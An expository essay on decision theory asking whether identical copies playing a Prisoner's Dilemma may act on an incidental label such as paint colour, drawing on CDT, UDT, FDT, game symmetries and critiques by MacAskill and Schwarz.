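# Whether identical decision-makers may act on an arbitrary label, such as a colour, when they play each other

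## The game between two copies and how the colour question arose

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions, and game theory covers cases where the result also depends on what other agents choose. One problem that involves both is the mirror match, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself and each knows that the other is a copy. Many writers hold that the copies should cooperate, because they will reason the same way and so make the same choice. But two copies always differ in some respects, such as where they stand, and one may be painted red and the other blue. If the agent can see its own colour, it seems able to follow a rule such as "cooperate if painted blue, defect if painted red", and then the copies no longer act alike. This raises the questions of whether a sensible agent would ever adopt that rule and whether there are games in which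 it should.

Paint of this kind is a label, meaning a feature that differs between the copies but doesn't change the payoffs or the available actions. The question of whether the copies may act on such a label came up in 2014, in the comments under an essay on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The essay's author had already added colours to the game, almost in passing.

### The token trade

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with that structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners who may each confess or stay silent. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaced the prisoners' story with a token game in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (September 2014). Two players sit in separate rooms, one red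 and one green. The player in the red room starts with a green token and the player in the green room with a red one. Without communicating, each decides whether to keep the token or give it to the organiser, who passes it to the other player. Each token a player ends up with pays $200 if it matches the player's room and $100 if it doesn't, so a player who keeps one token and receives the other collects $300.

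| | The other player gives | The other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **This player gives** | $200, $200 | $0, $300 |
| **This player keeps** | $300, $0 | $100, $100 |

The first amount in each cell goes to "this player". Giving is cooperating and keeping is defecting. A player's payoff is usually written R when both cooperate ($200 here), S when only the other player defects ($0), T when only this player defects ($300) and P when both defect ($100). Any symmetric game in which T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

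Suppose the other player gives with probability p. Giving then brings an expected 200p dollars, while keeping brings 300p + 100(1 − p) = 200p + 100. Keeping is therefore worth $100 more whatever p is, because a player's own token is worth $100 to them and what they do with it doesn't affect whether they receive the other one. This means that keeping strictly dominates giving. The other player can run the same calculation, so both keep and collect $100 each, though each would have received $200 if both had given. This outcome, mutual defection, is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

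Soares accepts this result when the opponent is a stranger who reasons by dominance. Such an opponent will keep, and the player does better to keep too.

### When the other player is a copy

He objects once the organiser clones the player and puts the clone in the other room. Both copies apply the same reasoning to nearly the same problem, so they will make the same decision. This rules out the two cells of the table in which one gives and the other keeps. The copies will get $200 each if they give and $100 each if they keep, so a copy should give.

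Neither copy's decision causes the other's. The argument relies on a logical connection between the two decisions, which are outputs of the same procedure. Hofstadter compared this to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13. Both will get 39, though neither influences the other.

The idea comes from a *Scientific American* column of June 1983, which Hofstadter (1985) reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*. He had sent twenty friends a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each sent back a single letter, C or D, as their move against all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. If everyone sent C, each player would collect $57; if everyone sent D, $19. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning dictates an answer at all, it dictates the same answer to everyone who reasons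 well, so a player need only ask whether a world of all C's is better than a world of all D's. He called players who see this superrational. Most of his friends did not see it. Of the first seven replies he describes, five were D's, including one from Sidney Nagel, who defected because his choice could not affect anybody else's. Abram Demski and his co-writers note in an Alignment Forum entry on superrationality that Hofstadter never published a full theory of it, but that one can infer from his examples the principle that in symmetric games, players should reason as if they also controlled the other player's policy. If the players have different colours, it is less clear whether the game counts as symmetric.

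The philosopher David Lewis had reached the same puzzle from another side. In Newcomb's problem an agent may take or leave a visible thousand dollars, and will receive a million if and only if a predictor has foreseen that the agent will leave the thousand. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, offered each of two prisoners a thousand dollars and let each receive a million if and only if the other declined the thousand. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each prisoner also faces a Newcomb problem in which the fellow prisoner's choice does the work of the prediction. The best way to predict someone, Lewis remarked, is to build a replica of the person, put it in a replica of the predicament and watch. A fellow prisoner is a replica that happens to be at hand, usually a poor one. (For the case of a very good one he points to Robert Nozick, who had described a dilemma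 between twins a decade earlier.)

The token trade is Lewis's game with smaller sums. Each player can take or decline $100, and receives a separate $200 if and only if the other player declines. Lewis calculated that someone who goes by what a choice indicates, and not only by what it causes, will decline the small prize once the estimated chance that the two players decide alike exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. That threshold is 50.05% for Lewis's sums and 75% for the token trade, where r is one half. The chance of deciding alike is well above 75% for a copy, and might also be above it for a close relative.

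Lewis himself would have defected anyway. He thought it rational to take the thousand, however alike the partners were and however certain they were of deciding alike, because what each gains or loses from the other's choice does not depend on his own. So people who agree that the copies will match can still disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate.

Soares also posted *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* on the discussion forum LessWrong, where readers questioned the same point. Some thought the puzzle disappeared if the two impossible outcomes were removed from the table before any dominance reasoning, since even a believer in dominance would then pick $200 over $100. The reply was that this treats a logical connection as a causal one, since nobody would say that one choice causes the other if the twin were a light-year away. A commenter raised a different objection on behalf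 of those who favour dominance, which was that the comparison tacitly changes the opponent. If the opponent's program is held fixed, for example as one that cooperates, a defector gets $300 from it and a cooperator gets $200. Cooperation does better only if the opponent's program is stipulated to be a copy of whoever is playing. This objection returns in the exchange about colour.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

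The dominance argument relies on causal decision theory (CDT), which says to judge an act only by what it causes. Soares explains the procedure using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent finds the node for its own action, replaces it with a constant ("always give", then "always keep"), leaves alone everything the action does not cause, and compares the expected payoffs. In a mirror match, a CDT agent leaves the other copy's decision alone, so it assigns that decision the same probability p under both replacements, repeats the sum above, and keeps its token. Soares thinks this is plainly a mistake, because the two nodes must have the same value and the procedure evaluates combinations in which they differ.

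Updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses among policies. A policy is a rule specifying what to do for each observation the agent might make. The agent picks the policy with the best expected result under its prior, which is the set of probabilities it holds before it observes anything, including its own colour. It then does what that policy prescribes for what it has observed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* described this as finding the best conditional strategy and applying it to one's present state of knowledge. When both copies run UDT, the same procedure determines both acts, so each copy gets $200 under "always give" and $100 under "always keep", and the agent gives. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a later post that disputes this conclusion for more realistic twins, reports this as the standard reasoning for UDT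 and its close relatives.

An agent may act differently when it chooses a program than when it chooses a single move. Soares proposed a game that shows this to a doubter in the same comments. You hand Soares a program that outputs either "give" or "keep". He plays it against itself in a token trade and pays you what the first instance wins. You should be willing to pay $150 to take part, since a program that gives will win $200. Another commenter pointed out that a CDT agent would also accept and would submit the program that gives, because writing the program causes both moves. If the same agent were inside one of the rooms, with the program already running in both, it would keep its token. Soares agreed, and had been saving the point for a later post.

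An agent that chooses a policy can make its action depend on colour, which it cannot do when it simply chooses between giving and keeping. If it will observe one of two colours and has two actions, it can choose among four policies. Two of them, "always cooperate" and "always defect", ignore the colour. The other two are colour strategies, "cooperate if blue, defect if red" and the same with the colours exchanged. A UDT agent considers all four.

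### Red rooms, green rooms and paint

Soares anticipated this difficulty. Immediately after saying that a copy is guaranteed to pick the same action as the player, he adds in brackets that the game "isn't completely symmetric". One copy sits in a red room holding a green token and the other in a green room holding a red one, so their inputs differ slightly, and a program that can tell the colours apart could give in one room and keep in the other. Anyone who wants to nitpick, he writes, should imagine having to write a deterministic program that is red/green colour-blind and will play a copy of itself. Such a program can neither toss a coin to decide nor respond to the colours, so the two copies must make the same decision. Soares then continues his case against CDT, remarking that he has swept determinism and asymmetry under the rug.

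Colour affects the payoffs in the token trade, since the player in the red room wants the red token. It can still be treated as a label because swapping red and green throughout the description leaves the game unchanged, with the same payoff table for each player. Colour can't be treated this way in another game from the comments, where the organiser clones an agent, pays the red clone a million dollars and fines the blue one a million.

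The idea of painting the copies came up in a long argument on LessWrong over whether CDT ever does better than UDT when nobody can read the agent's mind. A critic of UDT gave the example of an opponent program built around UDT's own code. A defender replied that a UDT agent would do just as well against that program as a CDT agent if its state of knowledge differed even trivially from the one written into the program. The critic expected most attempts to implement UDT to produce agents that treat irrelevant details as irrelevant and cooperate regardless. Anyone who denied that, the critic said, "should also think that UDT will defect in a mirror matchup" once somebody has painted the two copies different colours. The defender answered that, depending on the set-up, a detail in memory that looks irrelevant may be vital, because an agent can use it to work out whether it is really playing or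 is only a simulation inside the opponent.

The critic then described a mirror match between two instances of UDT. After they are created, somebody paints one red and the other blue, and nothing else distinguishes them. The critic argued that, on the defender's view, the red copy will observe that it can map different states of knowledge to different outputs, so it can adopt the strategy of cooperating if painted blue and defecting if painted red. The blue copy will reason the same way, and they will fail to cooperate. On this argument, a UDT agent that may act on trivial details loses the mirror match, which was the main example in the case against CDT, while one that may not has no defence against the critic's opponent program.

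The defender called the colour strategy silly in this scenario, arguing that each copy is selfish and thinks only in terms of "my colour" and "the other colour", so the copies will see that they are reasoning the same way and will both do the same thing. The defender added that, depending on the set-up, the red copy's prior should give equal probability to being painted red and to being painted blue, so it would be silly for that copy to try to make the outcome favour red.

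Each reason took up a single sentence. The defender then moved straight on to the opponent program, where acting on the colour might well be advantageous. The critic began the next comment with "OK. Fine. Point taken" and proposed a repaired opponent that would randomise the irrelevant experiences of the agent it simulated.

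## What makes a feature of a program incidental

The critic and the defender in that exchange agreed that some details are irrelevant, but neither explained how to recognise one. One way is to swap the feature's values between the players. If the game stays the same, the feature is incidental to that game. Suppose the copy in the left-hand room is red and the copy in the right-hand room is blue. If we swap their colours, both copies still have the same two actions and win the same amounts from each combination of actions, so colour is incidental. It isn't incidental if the organiser pays or fines the copies according to their colour, because swapping colours then changes who gets the money.

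Variable names and comments in the source code also pass this exchange test. If one copy's code calls a variable x where the other's has y, swapping the names changes no payoff. Compilers discard comments, and consistently renaming variables doesn't alter what the program computes, so the running program normally can't detect these features or follow a policy such as "cooperate if the variable is called x". Names and comments could affect the game only if a person or program reads the code, as some opponent programs do.

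A program can receive a memory or a serial number as an input. Suppose one copy remembers porridge for breakfast and the other remembers toast. The memory is incidental if nothing depends on breakfast. But if the experimenter serves porridge only to the copy whose winnings will count, swapping the memories gives each copy false evidence about its position, so the memory fails the test. The defender had this sort of case in mind when warning that a detail may only look irrelevant. A serial number passes the test in an ordinary mirror match but fails if, for example, the organiser gives a bonus to the copy with the lower number.

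A feature can pass the test even if the program's choice depends on it. The test concerns payoffs and available actions, which are the same for a program that cooperates only when it is blue as for one that ignores its colour.

### Symmetries of a game

Game theorists have a precise version of this test. A finite game consists of some players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, use a definition that they credit to John Nash's work of 1951. A symmetry is a one-to-one relabelling φ of all the actions in the game. It must send all of one player's actions to the actions of a single player, so that it also relabels the players, turning player i into player π(i). It must also preserve payoffs. If u(i, a) is what player i gets from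 the combination of actions a, then for every i and every a

u(i, a) = u(π(i), φ(a)).

For the painted Prisoner's Dilemma, let φ be the relabelling that swaps the red and blue copies and leaves each action unchanged. If red cooperates and blue defects, red gets S. After the relabelling, blue cooperates and red defects, and blue gets S. The other combinations work the same way with R, T and P, so φ is a symmetry. Two players with two actions each allow only eight relabellings. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, φ and the trivial relabelling, which changes nothing, preserve every payoff, while the other six each change at least one.

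The players' strategies respect a symmetry if applying it leaves them as they were. In practice this means that two actions have the same probability whenever the symmetry turns one into the other. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that respects all of its symmetries. In the mirror match, respecting the symmetry means that red and blue cooperate with the same probability q. If they randomise independently, each expects

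200q² + 300q(1 − q) + 100(1 − q)² = 100 + 100q dollars.

This is highest at q = 1, where both cooperate and get $200. But the only Nash equilibrium is at q = 0, where both defect. Nash's theorem therefore doesn't settle the dispute about whether copies should cooperate. People on either side can accept the symmetry, and if they do, they agree that blue will not cooperate while red defects.

Nash showed that a symmetric equilibrium exists, but its existence alone doesn't give anyone a reason to play it. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave a reason in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They wanted a theory that selects a single equilibrium for every game, and they required that the selection not depend on the names of the players or actions. If you rename things in the game, the names in the solution should change to match, and nothing else should change. Exchanging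 red and blue leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma unchanged, so it must also leave the solution unchanged, which means the solution respects the symmetry. Nash's theorem guarantees that such a theory always has at least one equilibrium to select.

Requiring a strategy to respect a game's symmetries can lower the players' scores. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pick one of four colours. They get 12 points each if they both pick the same one of three colours, 10 each if they both pick red, and nothing if they pick differently. The three better colours differ only in name, so a strategy that respects the symmetries picks each with equal probability. If both players pick red with probability r, each expects 10r² + 4(1 − r)² points, since players who both avoid red match only one time in three. They do best by always picking red, which gives them 10 points each. If they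 could agree beforehand on one of the other colours, they would get 12 each.

Copies have less choice than separate agents about whether to respect a game's symmetries. Tewolde and colleagues remark that there seems to be no sharp line between several copies of one agent, a single agent who forgets having faced the same situation before, and separate agents who respect the game's symmetries. In each case, one strategy has to cover several decision points. But if the copies can see their colours, the strategy can contain a different instruction for each colour, so the comparison holds only if they can't see the colours or don't use them.

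An agent might also fail to notice that its game is symmetric. Checking eight relabellings is easy, but Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game has any non-trivial symmetry is in general as hard as deciding whether a network can be mapped onto itself in a non-trivial way. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem. Even two-player games are this hard if the players have many actions. The difficulty disappears if the relabelling may rearrange only the players and not the actions, as in the exchange of paint, so it is easy to check that paint is incidental.

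### The token trade

The token trade is a harder case because its rules mention colours. Each player starts with the token that matches the other player's room. Suppose the organiser repaints the rooms, swapping red and green, and leaves the tokens where they are. Each player now starts with the token that matches their own room. If both keep, they get $200 each; if both give, they get $100 each. A player who keeps while the other gives still collects $300 and leaves the other with nothing. Keeping still dominates, but both players now do better if both keep than if both give, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

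Exchanging only the token colours also changes the payoffs. Only exchanging both the room and token colours restores the original payoffs. So neither room colour nor token colour is incidental on its own, but the difference between "red room, green token" and "green room, red token" is incidental. Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, is similar. Tewolde and colleagues point out that exchanging the players in that game counts as a symmetry only if we also exchange one player's two actions.

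Soares's argument for giving relies on the copies choosing the same action, but "the same action" can be defined in two ways in this game. It can mean that both players give or both keep, or it can mean that both follow the same rule about the token's colour. Under the second definition, two players who follow the instruction "give the red token, keep the green one" choose the same action, even though the player in the green room gives and the player in the red room keeps.

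| Instruction both copies follow | Red room (holds green) | Green room (holds red) | Payoffs (red room, green room) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the token I hold | gives | gives | $200, $200 |
| Keep the token I hold | keeps | keeps | $100, $100 |
| Give the red token, keep the green one | keeps | gives | $300, $0 |
| Give the green token, keep the red one | gives | keeps | $0, $300 |

A copy that matches actions by role will compare $200 with $100 and give. If it matches them by colour instead, it will compare $300 with $0, and only the two outcomes that Soares ruled out remain.

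In this game, the payoffs determine which matching respects the symmetry. If both copies follow the instruction "give the red token, keep the green one", the player in the red room gets $300 and the player in the green room gets nothing. Matching by colour exchanges the players but keeps this instruction the same, so if it were a symmetry of the game, the player in the green room would have to get $300 too. The only symmetry that exchanges the players is matching by role.

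Running the same program on the same input guarantees the same output, but whether the same output amounts to the same action depends on how the organiser has set up the game. If a program never learns which room it is in and can only print "red" or "green" to name the token to move, both copies will print the same word, and one player will take everything.

### The identifiability problem

A forum post, *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, turns this into a general objection to superrationality. In its penny correlation game, two exact copies each choose heads or tails and win one unit of utility each if they choose alike. Each copy reasons that the other will make the same choice, picks heads because it comes first alphabetically, and wins. In the anti-correlation game, they win only if they choose differently. By the same reasoning, any definite choice loses.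 A copy's best option is to toss a coin, which wins half the time if the two tosses are independent and never if the copies' random number generators are also copies.

The two games differ only in what one of the players calls heads and tails. In classical game theory, renaming the options makes no difference, and Harsanyi and Selten made that a requirement. The post's author thinks the copies reason correctly in both games and concludes that superrationality has to treat options differently depending on their names. A game theory built on superrationality is therefore likely to be less tidy than the classical one.

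This is a real drawback, but how much it matters depends on the game. In both penny games, one can swap the players by matching heads with heads or heads with tails, and both swaps preserve the payoffs, so one can't tell from the payoffs which actions correspond. Players who respected every symmetry would toss fair coins and expect half a unit in either game. Copies do better than that in the correlation game because they share an arbitrary habit, such as going by alphabetical order. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, only one way of swapping the players preserves the payoffs, so copies can tell which actions correspond without a shared habit. The case for cooperating in a mirror match therefore still holds, as long as equal outputs lead to corresponding actions.

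People who replied to the post mostly disputed whether the two penny games were ever the same. One reader compared them to two standard problems in distributed computing: getting identical processes to agree and getting them to differ. Engineers treat these as separate problems because a method for one need not solve the other. Another reader said the question is whether the players and their surroundings are physically identical, as far as the players can tell. If the players can see that they are number 1 and number 2, they can use the numbers to choose differently. The author replied that in that case the twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma needn't play the same way either. Copies are guaranteed to act alike only when they have identical inputs, and copies painted different colours have different inputs if they can see the paint.

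### When two programs count as one algorithm

Anyone who claims that the red copy and the blue copy run one algorithm needs a standard for setting aside the difference between them. Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, provides one. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent who treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best result. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on it, a relation they call subjunctive dependence. Their example is a pair of calculators of different design, on opposite sides of the globe, that both answer 7336 when somebody enters 6288 + 1048. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe such results as identical for logical rather than causal reasons.

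By this standard, a calculator's casing and circuitry are incidental, and so are a program's comments and variable names. Paint that the agent can see is less straightforward, because a function may give different outputs for different inputs. Here f(red) is what the program does when it sees that it is red, and f(blue) is what it does when it sees that it is blue. Both copies of a program that follows the colour strategy compute the same function, with f(blue) = cooperate and f(red) = defect. Computing the same function makes copies act alike only if they have the same input or f ignores the colour.

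Will MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there too, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If the foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, plus our choice of how to read their displays. Whether a predictor or a twin runs your algorithm would then depend on an arbitrary reading, and so would which act is right under FDT. He adds that most accounts of computation allow a physical process to run very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy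 happened to mirror the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its decision.

The foreign calculator raises much the same difficulty as the penny games, because reversing the sign on one display is like swapping the names of heads and tails for one player.

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gave an output it does not give. This is impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what would be likely if it were true. Mathematicians who suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, accept whatever follows from it. By that rule, anything follows from the agent's supposition. For example, if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty and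 would also contain a million dollars.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent who imagines FDT giving a different output for one problem may hold its output for another problem fixed. The painted copies raise this question when the red copy considers what would happen if f(red) were "cooperate". If she holds f(blue) fixed, she reasons exactly as a CDT agent does and finds that defecting brings $100 more than cooperating. If she lets f(blue) change along with f(red), she finds that cooperating brings $200 and defecting $100. Saying that both copies run "the same function" doesn't determine which way she should reason.

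Schwarz gives another case in which the supposition covers too much. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So FDT recommends that he have children, although he can't now affect his father's choice. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use a more modest supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which at least could be true. For the painted copies, however, someone would still have to decide whether a red agent and a blue agent face the same problem.

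A commenter on MacAskill's critique gave the most direct reply to the calculator example. The two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling turns one into the other, and nobody needs to know whether they are "really" the same. If your simulation speaks French, it will output "une boîte" when you output "one box" and "deux boîtes" when you output "two boxes", and you can still compare the two pairs of outputs. You and the simulation also differ in weight, power consumption and running time. Those differences would matter if the outcome depended on them, but in Newcomb's problem it doesn't. This argument is close to the exchange test, and it gives a reason for choosing one reading of the display over another.

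Demski conceded more in his reply to the same critique. He called the lack of an account of such suppositions a big challenge for FDT, and agreed that a good account shouldn't involve the US economy. But he thinks we need facts about which computation is running anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. He also suggested treating the suppositions as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities. This would make the indeterminacy MacAskill pointed out less peculiar to FDT, though Demski accepts that less of it would still be better.

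*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) goes further and drops the question of when two algorithms are the same. The post responds to MacAskill, Schwarz and the critique *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026). It calls two functions f and g isomorphic if there are reversible relabellings of their inputs and outputs such that relabelling an input and then applying g gives the same result as applying f and then relabelling the output. The foreign calculator meets this condition because relabelling the outputs accounts for the minus sign. A relabelling can also group inputs, so that every way of typing "2+2=" counts as one input, and it need not cover everything the two systems do. According to the post, an agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy needs to know only that both will cooperate or both will defect.

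The agent starts with the action that CDT recommends and its expected payoff. It then searches for isomorphisms between its own decision process and other parts of the world, and calculates the expected payoff of acting on each, allowing for the chance that the isomorphism isn't real. If none of these payoffs is higher, it does what CDT recommends. In the token trade, suppose the agent assigns probability p to the other player's choice matching its own, and expects an unconnected player to keep. Giving then has an expected payoff of 200p dollars, compared with $100 for the action CDT recommends, so the agent gives if p is above one half. It can estimate p by comparing the two programs' code or by running both on many inputs to try to make them diverge.

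This deals well with the calculators, and it avoids Schwarz's impossible suppositions by relying on connections that people can check. It handles painted copies less well, because it allows so much relabelling. If both copies ignore their colours, "cooperate" in one corresponds to "cooperate" in the other. The copies are still isomorphic if both follow a colour strategy, but then "cooperate" in one corresponds to "defect" in the other. An agent that believed in this reversed correspondence would expect $300 from defecting, which is more than it can get from mutual cooperation. Only evidence about which correspondence holds could rule that out. For painted copies, the evidence would have to show whether the program responds to its colour, which the agent is still deciding.

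## Whether “cooperate if painted blue” is a coherent strategy

To decide whether to respond to its colour, an agent needs to know what would happen if two copies adopted "cooperate if painted blue". In the 2014 exchange, the critic said only that the blue copy would reason the same way as the red one, which left this unclear. If that means blue adopts the identical strategy, blue cooperates and red defects. If it means blue adopts whatever strategy suits blue, both defect.

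### One rule for both copies

Suppose both copies run a program with the instruction "cooperate if blue, defect if red". Each copy looks at its own paint, so the blue copy cooperates and gets $0, and the red copy defects and gets $300. This is not contradictory, because the program specifies one action for each colour it might see. It is as well defined as "always cooperate".

Programs can follow much odder rules. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between computer programs, said that if programs can read each other's code, one could cooperate when the fifth character of its opponent's code is an "a" and otherwise defect. The rules of such a game allow this program, he said, but nobody has a reason to submit it. The colour strategy is allowed too, so the remaining question is whether anyone has a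 reason to follow it.

Two copies would have a reason to follow the rule if they both wanted the red copy to get as much money as possible. The rule gives the red copy $300, the most any player can get in the token trade, and the blue copy would be content with $0. But the copies in a mirror match are normally selfish, and each wants money for itself. Since the red copy defects anyway, a selfish blue copy would get $100 by defecting too, instead of nothing by following the rule.

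### Favouring one's own colour

A selfish agent is more likely to want a rule that favours whichever colour it has. Under "favour my own colour", the red copy adopts "cooperate if blue, defect if red" and the blue copy adopts "cooperate if red, defect if blue". Both copies therefore defect, and each gets $100. Each policy calls for cooperation only if its holder has the other colour, so in a mirror match "favour my own colour" amounts to "always defect".

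| Red copy's policy | Blue copy's policy | What they do | Payoffs (red, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if blue, defect if red | The same | Red defects, blue cooperates | $300, $0 |
| Cooperate if red, defect if blue | The same | Red cooperates, blue defects | $0, $300 |
| Cooperate if blue, defect if red | Cooperate if red, defect if blue | Both defect | $100, $100 |
| Cooperate if red, defect if blue | Cooperate if blue, defect if red | Both cooperate | $200, $200 |

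In the bottom row, each copy adopts the policy that favours the other's colour. Each gets $200, the same as if both had ignored the paint and cooperated.

The red copy might still hope for $300. It could argue that the blue copy reasons the same way, and so will adopt the same policy. If both follow "cooperate if blue, defect if red", the red copy gets $300, more than any other policy would bring, so it should adopt that policy. This looks like the usual argument for cooperating with a copy, used here to justify exploiting one.

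The blue copy can go through the same steps with the colours exchanged, and it will settle on "cooperate if red, defect if blue". Each copy expects $300 and gets $100. The mistake is the claim that the other copy will adopt the same policy. Because they are copies, both go through the same reasoning. But each picks a policy because it favours "me", and "me" refers to the red copy in one room and the blue copy in the other, so they choose opposite policies.

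If the red copy corrects this mistake, it will assume that the blue copy adopts the mirror image of its own policy. It can then work out that none of its four policies would bring $300. "Always cooperate" and the policy that favours the other colour would each bring $200, and "always defect" and the policy that favours its own colour would each bring $100.

The red copy's original argument would work for an agent that chose its policy before anyone copied it. Suppose the organiser paints an agent red and lets it write down a policy that nobody can later revise. The organiser then makes a copy, which inherits the policy, and paints it blue. The red agent gets $300 and the blue copy gets nothing. But only one agent chooses here, whereas in the critic's scenario both instances choose after somebody has created and painted them.

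### Why colour-symmetric copies act alike

The defender's first reply in 2014 was that selfish copies think only of "my colour" and "the other colour", and so will act alike. One can turn this argument into a short proof.

Treat the decision procedure as a function d that takes the agent's own colour and the other copy's colour, along with a description of the game, and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The red copy computes d(mine red, other's blue) and the blue copy computes d(mine blue, other's red). A procedure is colour-symmetric if its output stays the same when we exchange the two colours throughout its input. Exchanging the colours in the red copy's input gives the blue copy's input, so

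d(mine red, other's blue) = d(mine blue, other's red).

So either both copies cooperate and get $200 each, or both defect and get $100 each. One copy can't get $300 while the other gets nothing.

The output in this proof has to be the action itself. A program that always prints "cooperate if blue, defect if red" prints the same words for both copies, but the copies then act differently, so the program as a whole isn't colour-symmetric. If a procedure chooses among policies, treating the colours alike means that swapping them in its input also swaps them in the policy it chooses. If the red copy chooses "cooperate if blue, defect if red", the blue copy chooses "cooperate if red, defect if blue", and both defect. Two copies can share a strategy such as "cooperate if blue, defect if red" only if something in their reasoning treats red differently from blue.

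The proof also assumes that the procedure doesn't toss coins. If it does, symmetry guarantees only that the copies cooperate with the same probability, and they may still act differently if their tosses are independent.

The colour-blind program in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* satisfies the condition trivially because it can't see the colours. But an agent can see its colour, think about it and still be colour-symmetric. This exposes a gap in the critic's argument that a UDT agent free to act on trivial details will lose the mirror match. Such an agent may compare all four policies without giving either colour special treatment. Its copies will then act alike, and they will cooperate because a UDT agent prefers $200 to $100.

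The proof doesn't show which action the copies choose, since a CDT agent can treat the colours symmetrically by defecting whatever colour it is. The case for cooperating still depends on the argument about logically connected decisions.

*Meta-agentic Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a forum post, calls the shared decision the "symmetric / conjugate choice". The word "conjugate" allows for cases where matching decisions look different from outside. In one example, two doctors want the same thing, but one believes that a village has malaria and the other believes that it has bird flu. Each can give up 5,000 doses of the medicine they believe in so that the village gets 10,000 doses of the other medicine. If both do this, the village ends up with more of each, so both doctors expect a better result than if neither had done it. The doctors give up different medicines, but swapping the two diseases throughout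 the story turns one decision into the other. Painted copies are a simpler case because swapping the colours leaves "cooperate" unchanged.

### Where a preference for red could come from

A procedure need not be colour-symmetric. A programmer can write "if I am red, defect; if I am blue, cooperate", and every copy of the program will run that rule. A critic can therefore say that the proof assumes the symmetry it needs. Whether this objection matters depends on how a selfish agent could come to treat red specially.

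A programmer who will receive only the red copy's winnings would have a reason to build in a preference for red. But then the colour decides whose winnings count, so it fails the exchange test and isn't a mere label. If the programmer will receive both copies' winnings, the preference costs $100, since the pair collects $300 under a colour strategy and $400 if both cooperate.

A preference for one colour strategy could also come from a convention for breaking ties. The two strategies are mirror images, so an agent with no reason to prefer either might take the one that comes first alphabetically, and its copy would do the same. But an agent needs a tie-breaker only when the tied policies are the best available, and a third policy could beat them both.

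The asymmetry might instead be in the agent's memories. Suppose the original agent grew up believing that red is lucky, and both copies remember this. The red copy's input is "mine red, other's blue, red is lucky". Exchanging the colours gives "mine blue, other's red, blue is lucky", which isn't the blue copy's input, because the blue copy also remembers that red is lucky. The proof therefore no longer applies, even if the procedure treats the colours alike. The copies are certain to act alike only if exchanging the colours leaves their shared memories unchanged, or if the procedure ignores the memories that would change.

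This is probably the most realistic way for the symmetry to break, since any agent with a history will have met red and blue in different circumstances. But it gives a selfish agent no reason to act on the difference. Believing that red is lucky doesn't change what anyone gets in the token trade. If both copies treat that belief as a cue for the red copy to defect and the blue copy to cooperate, the blue copy bears the loss.

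The agent might also care about red things. It would then want the red copy to win even if it were the blue copy, so the shared colour strategy would serve it well. But this agent isn't selfish, and the dollar amounts no longer measure what it wants.

A selfish agent that finds it is red wants both copies to follow a rule that favours red, but only because that would raise its own payoff. If it had found it was blue, it would have wanted a rule that favours blue for the same reason. Selfishness therefore gives it a reason to favour "my colour", which is a colour-symmetric preference, but no reason to favour red as such. The defender's remark about "my colour" and "the other colour" was right about this. A selfish agent can still have an arbitrary preference for red, but that would be an accident, like a bug, and not a result of its selfishness.

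### Self-defeating aims

Each copy gets $100 if both try to favour their own colour, and $200 if neither does. Such an aim could be called self-defeating. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguished several meanings of that term in *Reasons and Persons* and applied them to theories that give people aims, such as the theory that each person should do what is best for himself.

A theory is directly individually self-defeating if someone who successfully follows it is certain, by doing so, to cause his own aims under the theory to be achieved less well than if he hadn't. It is directly collectively self-defeating if everyone in a group who successfully follow it together are certain, by doing so, to cause each member's aims to be achieved less well than if none of them had. "Directly" means that the acts themselves cause the harm. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, contrasts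 this with indirect self-defeat, which results from trying to follow the theory or being disposed to follow it.

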